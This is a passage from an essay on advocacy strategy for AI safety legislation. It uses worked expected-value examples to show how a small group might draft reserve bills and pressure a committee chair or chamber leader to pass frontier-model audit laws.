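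A reserve bill should cover more than the last incident. It should specify which agency acts, what that agency can order in the first week, what evidence it needs and when its emergency powers expire. The bill also needs a sponsor in each party who has agreed to introduce it, and a shorter version that could fit into the annual defence bill. A few lawyers can do this for far less than one contested primary costs.

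Preparation also guards against a bad law. After an accident, companies might offer a weak bill in exchange for overriding state laws, and a president might prefer secret powers to public standards. Legislators in a hurry are more likely to reject those proposals if a better one is ready.

### A small group and a hostile committee chair

A hypothetical group has $300,000 to spend over a year and wants a state law requiring independent safety audits of frontier models. Most legislators say they would vote for it, but the chair of the technology committee, who won her last election by 40 points, refuses to schedule the bill.

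The group should first spend perhaps $20,000 to find out why. It can ask her staff, her colleagues, and the unions and employers in her district. If she is worried about costs for small firms, exempting them might resolve her objection. She might instead believe that audits would drive a large employer out of her district, and nothing in the bill could change her mind.

Spending the $300,000 on a campaign against her would then waste it. In the terms of the earlier worked example, she would gain 1 and lose 9 by conceding, a net loss of 8. She values her seat at 20, so she will give way only if refusing adds at least 40 percentage points to her risk of defeat. In a seat this safe, the whole sum might add 3 points, an expected loss of only 0.6, and she could use the attack to raise money.

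The leader of the chamber is a better target. He can send the bill to another committee, and he doesn't care about audits either way. On a scale where keeping his majority is worth 30 to him, avoiding a fight with the chair is worth 3. That majority depends on three members who each won by less than two percentage points. The group spends $180,000 on an organiser in each of their districts, recruits volunteers, and announces that it will help candidates with a record of supporting the bill. All three members ask him for a vote. If he thinks the group's help would raise his chance of keeping the majority by 10 percentage points, that help is worth 3 to him, just enough to move him. If he thinks it would add only 5 points, it is worth 1.5, and he leaves the bill where it is.

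The plan could therefore easily fail, so the group keeps back $60,000 for a version of the bill that could pass quickly after an accident and the remaining $40,000 for helping a sponsor in a second state. It also needs legal advice, because American charities can't support or oppose candidates, and trading campaign help for a particular official act could be a crime.

### What if the group has misread the chair?

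The chair may like the bill but be waiting for the leader's permission, which she would rather not admit. Suppose that in that case quiet help gives the bill a 50% chance, and a public attack on her cuts that to 10%. If she is hostile, suppose the bill has no chance with quiet help and a 15% chance with a public attack. On these numbers, the group should attack only if it is at least 73% sure that she is hostile. The threshold is high because attacking her lowers the bill's chance by 40 percentage points if she is an ally and raises it by only 15 if she is an opponent.

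When Trahan and a Republican colleague proposed a federal AI law that would have overridden state ones, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against her. Leicht, who liked the draft, writes that the advertisements linked the override to murders and school shootings and left out what the bill would do for safety. He worries that other politicians will learn to keep new ideas to themselves. Trahan later dropped the override, as the group wanted, though perhaps more because of the election than the advertisements. She has remained an ally, so the attack did less harm than Leicht feared.

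Advocates can also mistake an indifferent or hostile official for a supportive one, which is probably more common than the opposite mistake and less obvious. Such an official can accept briefings for years, and each friendly meeting feels like progress to the people who arranged it. Secrecy makes the error harder to notice. Halfmann suggests that open policymaking gives activists better information. If so, they are most likely to misjudge the White House, which won't publish its framework for AI models.

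A group can limit both risks by starting quietly and setting a date to review the results, since it is easier to go from briefing officials to pressuring them than to go back. Before the first meeting, it should write down what a willing official would have done by the review date, such as sponsoring the bill or holding a hearing. For the committee chair, that date should be early enough in the session that the leader still has time to move the bill.
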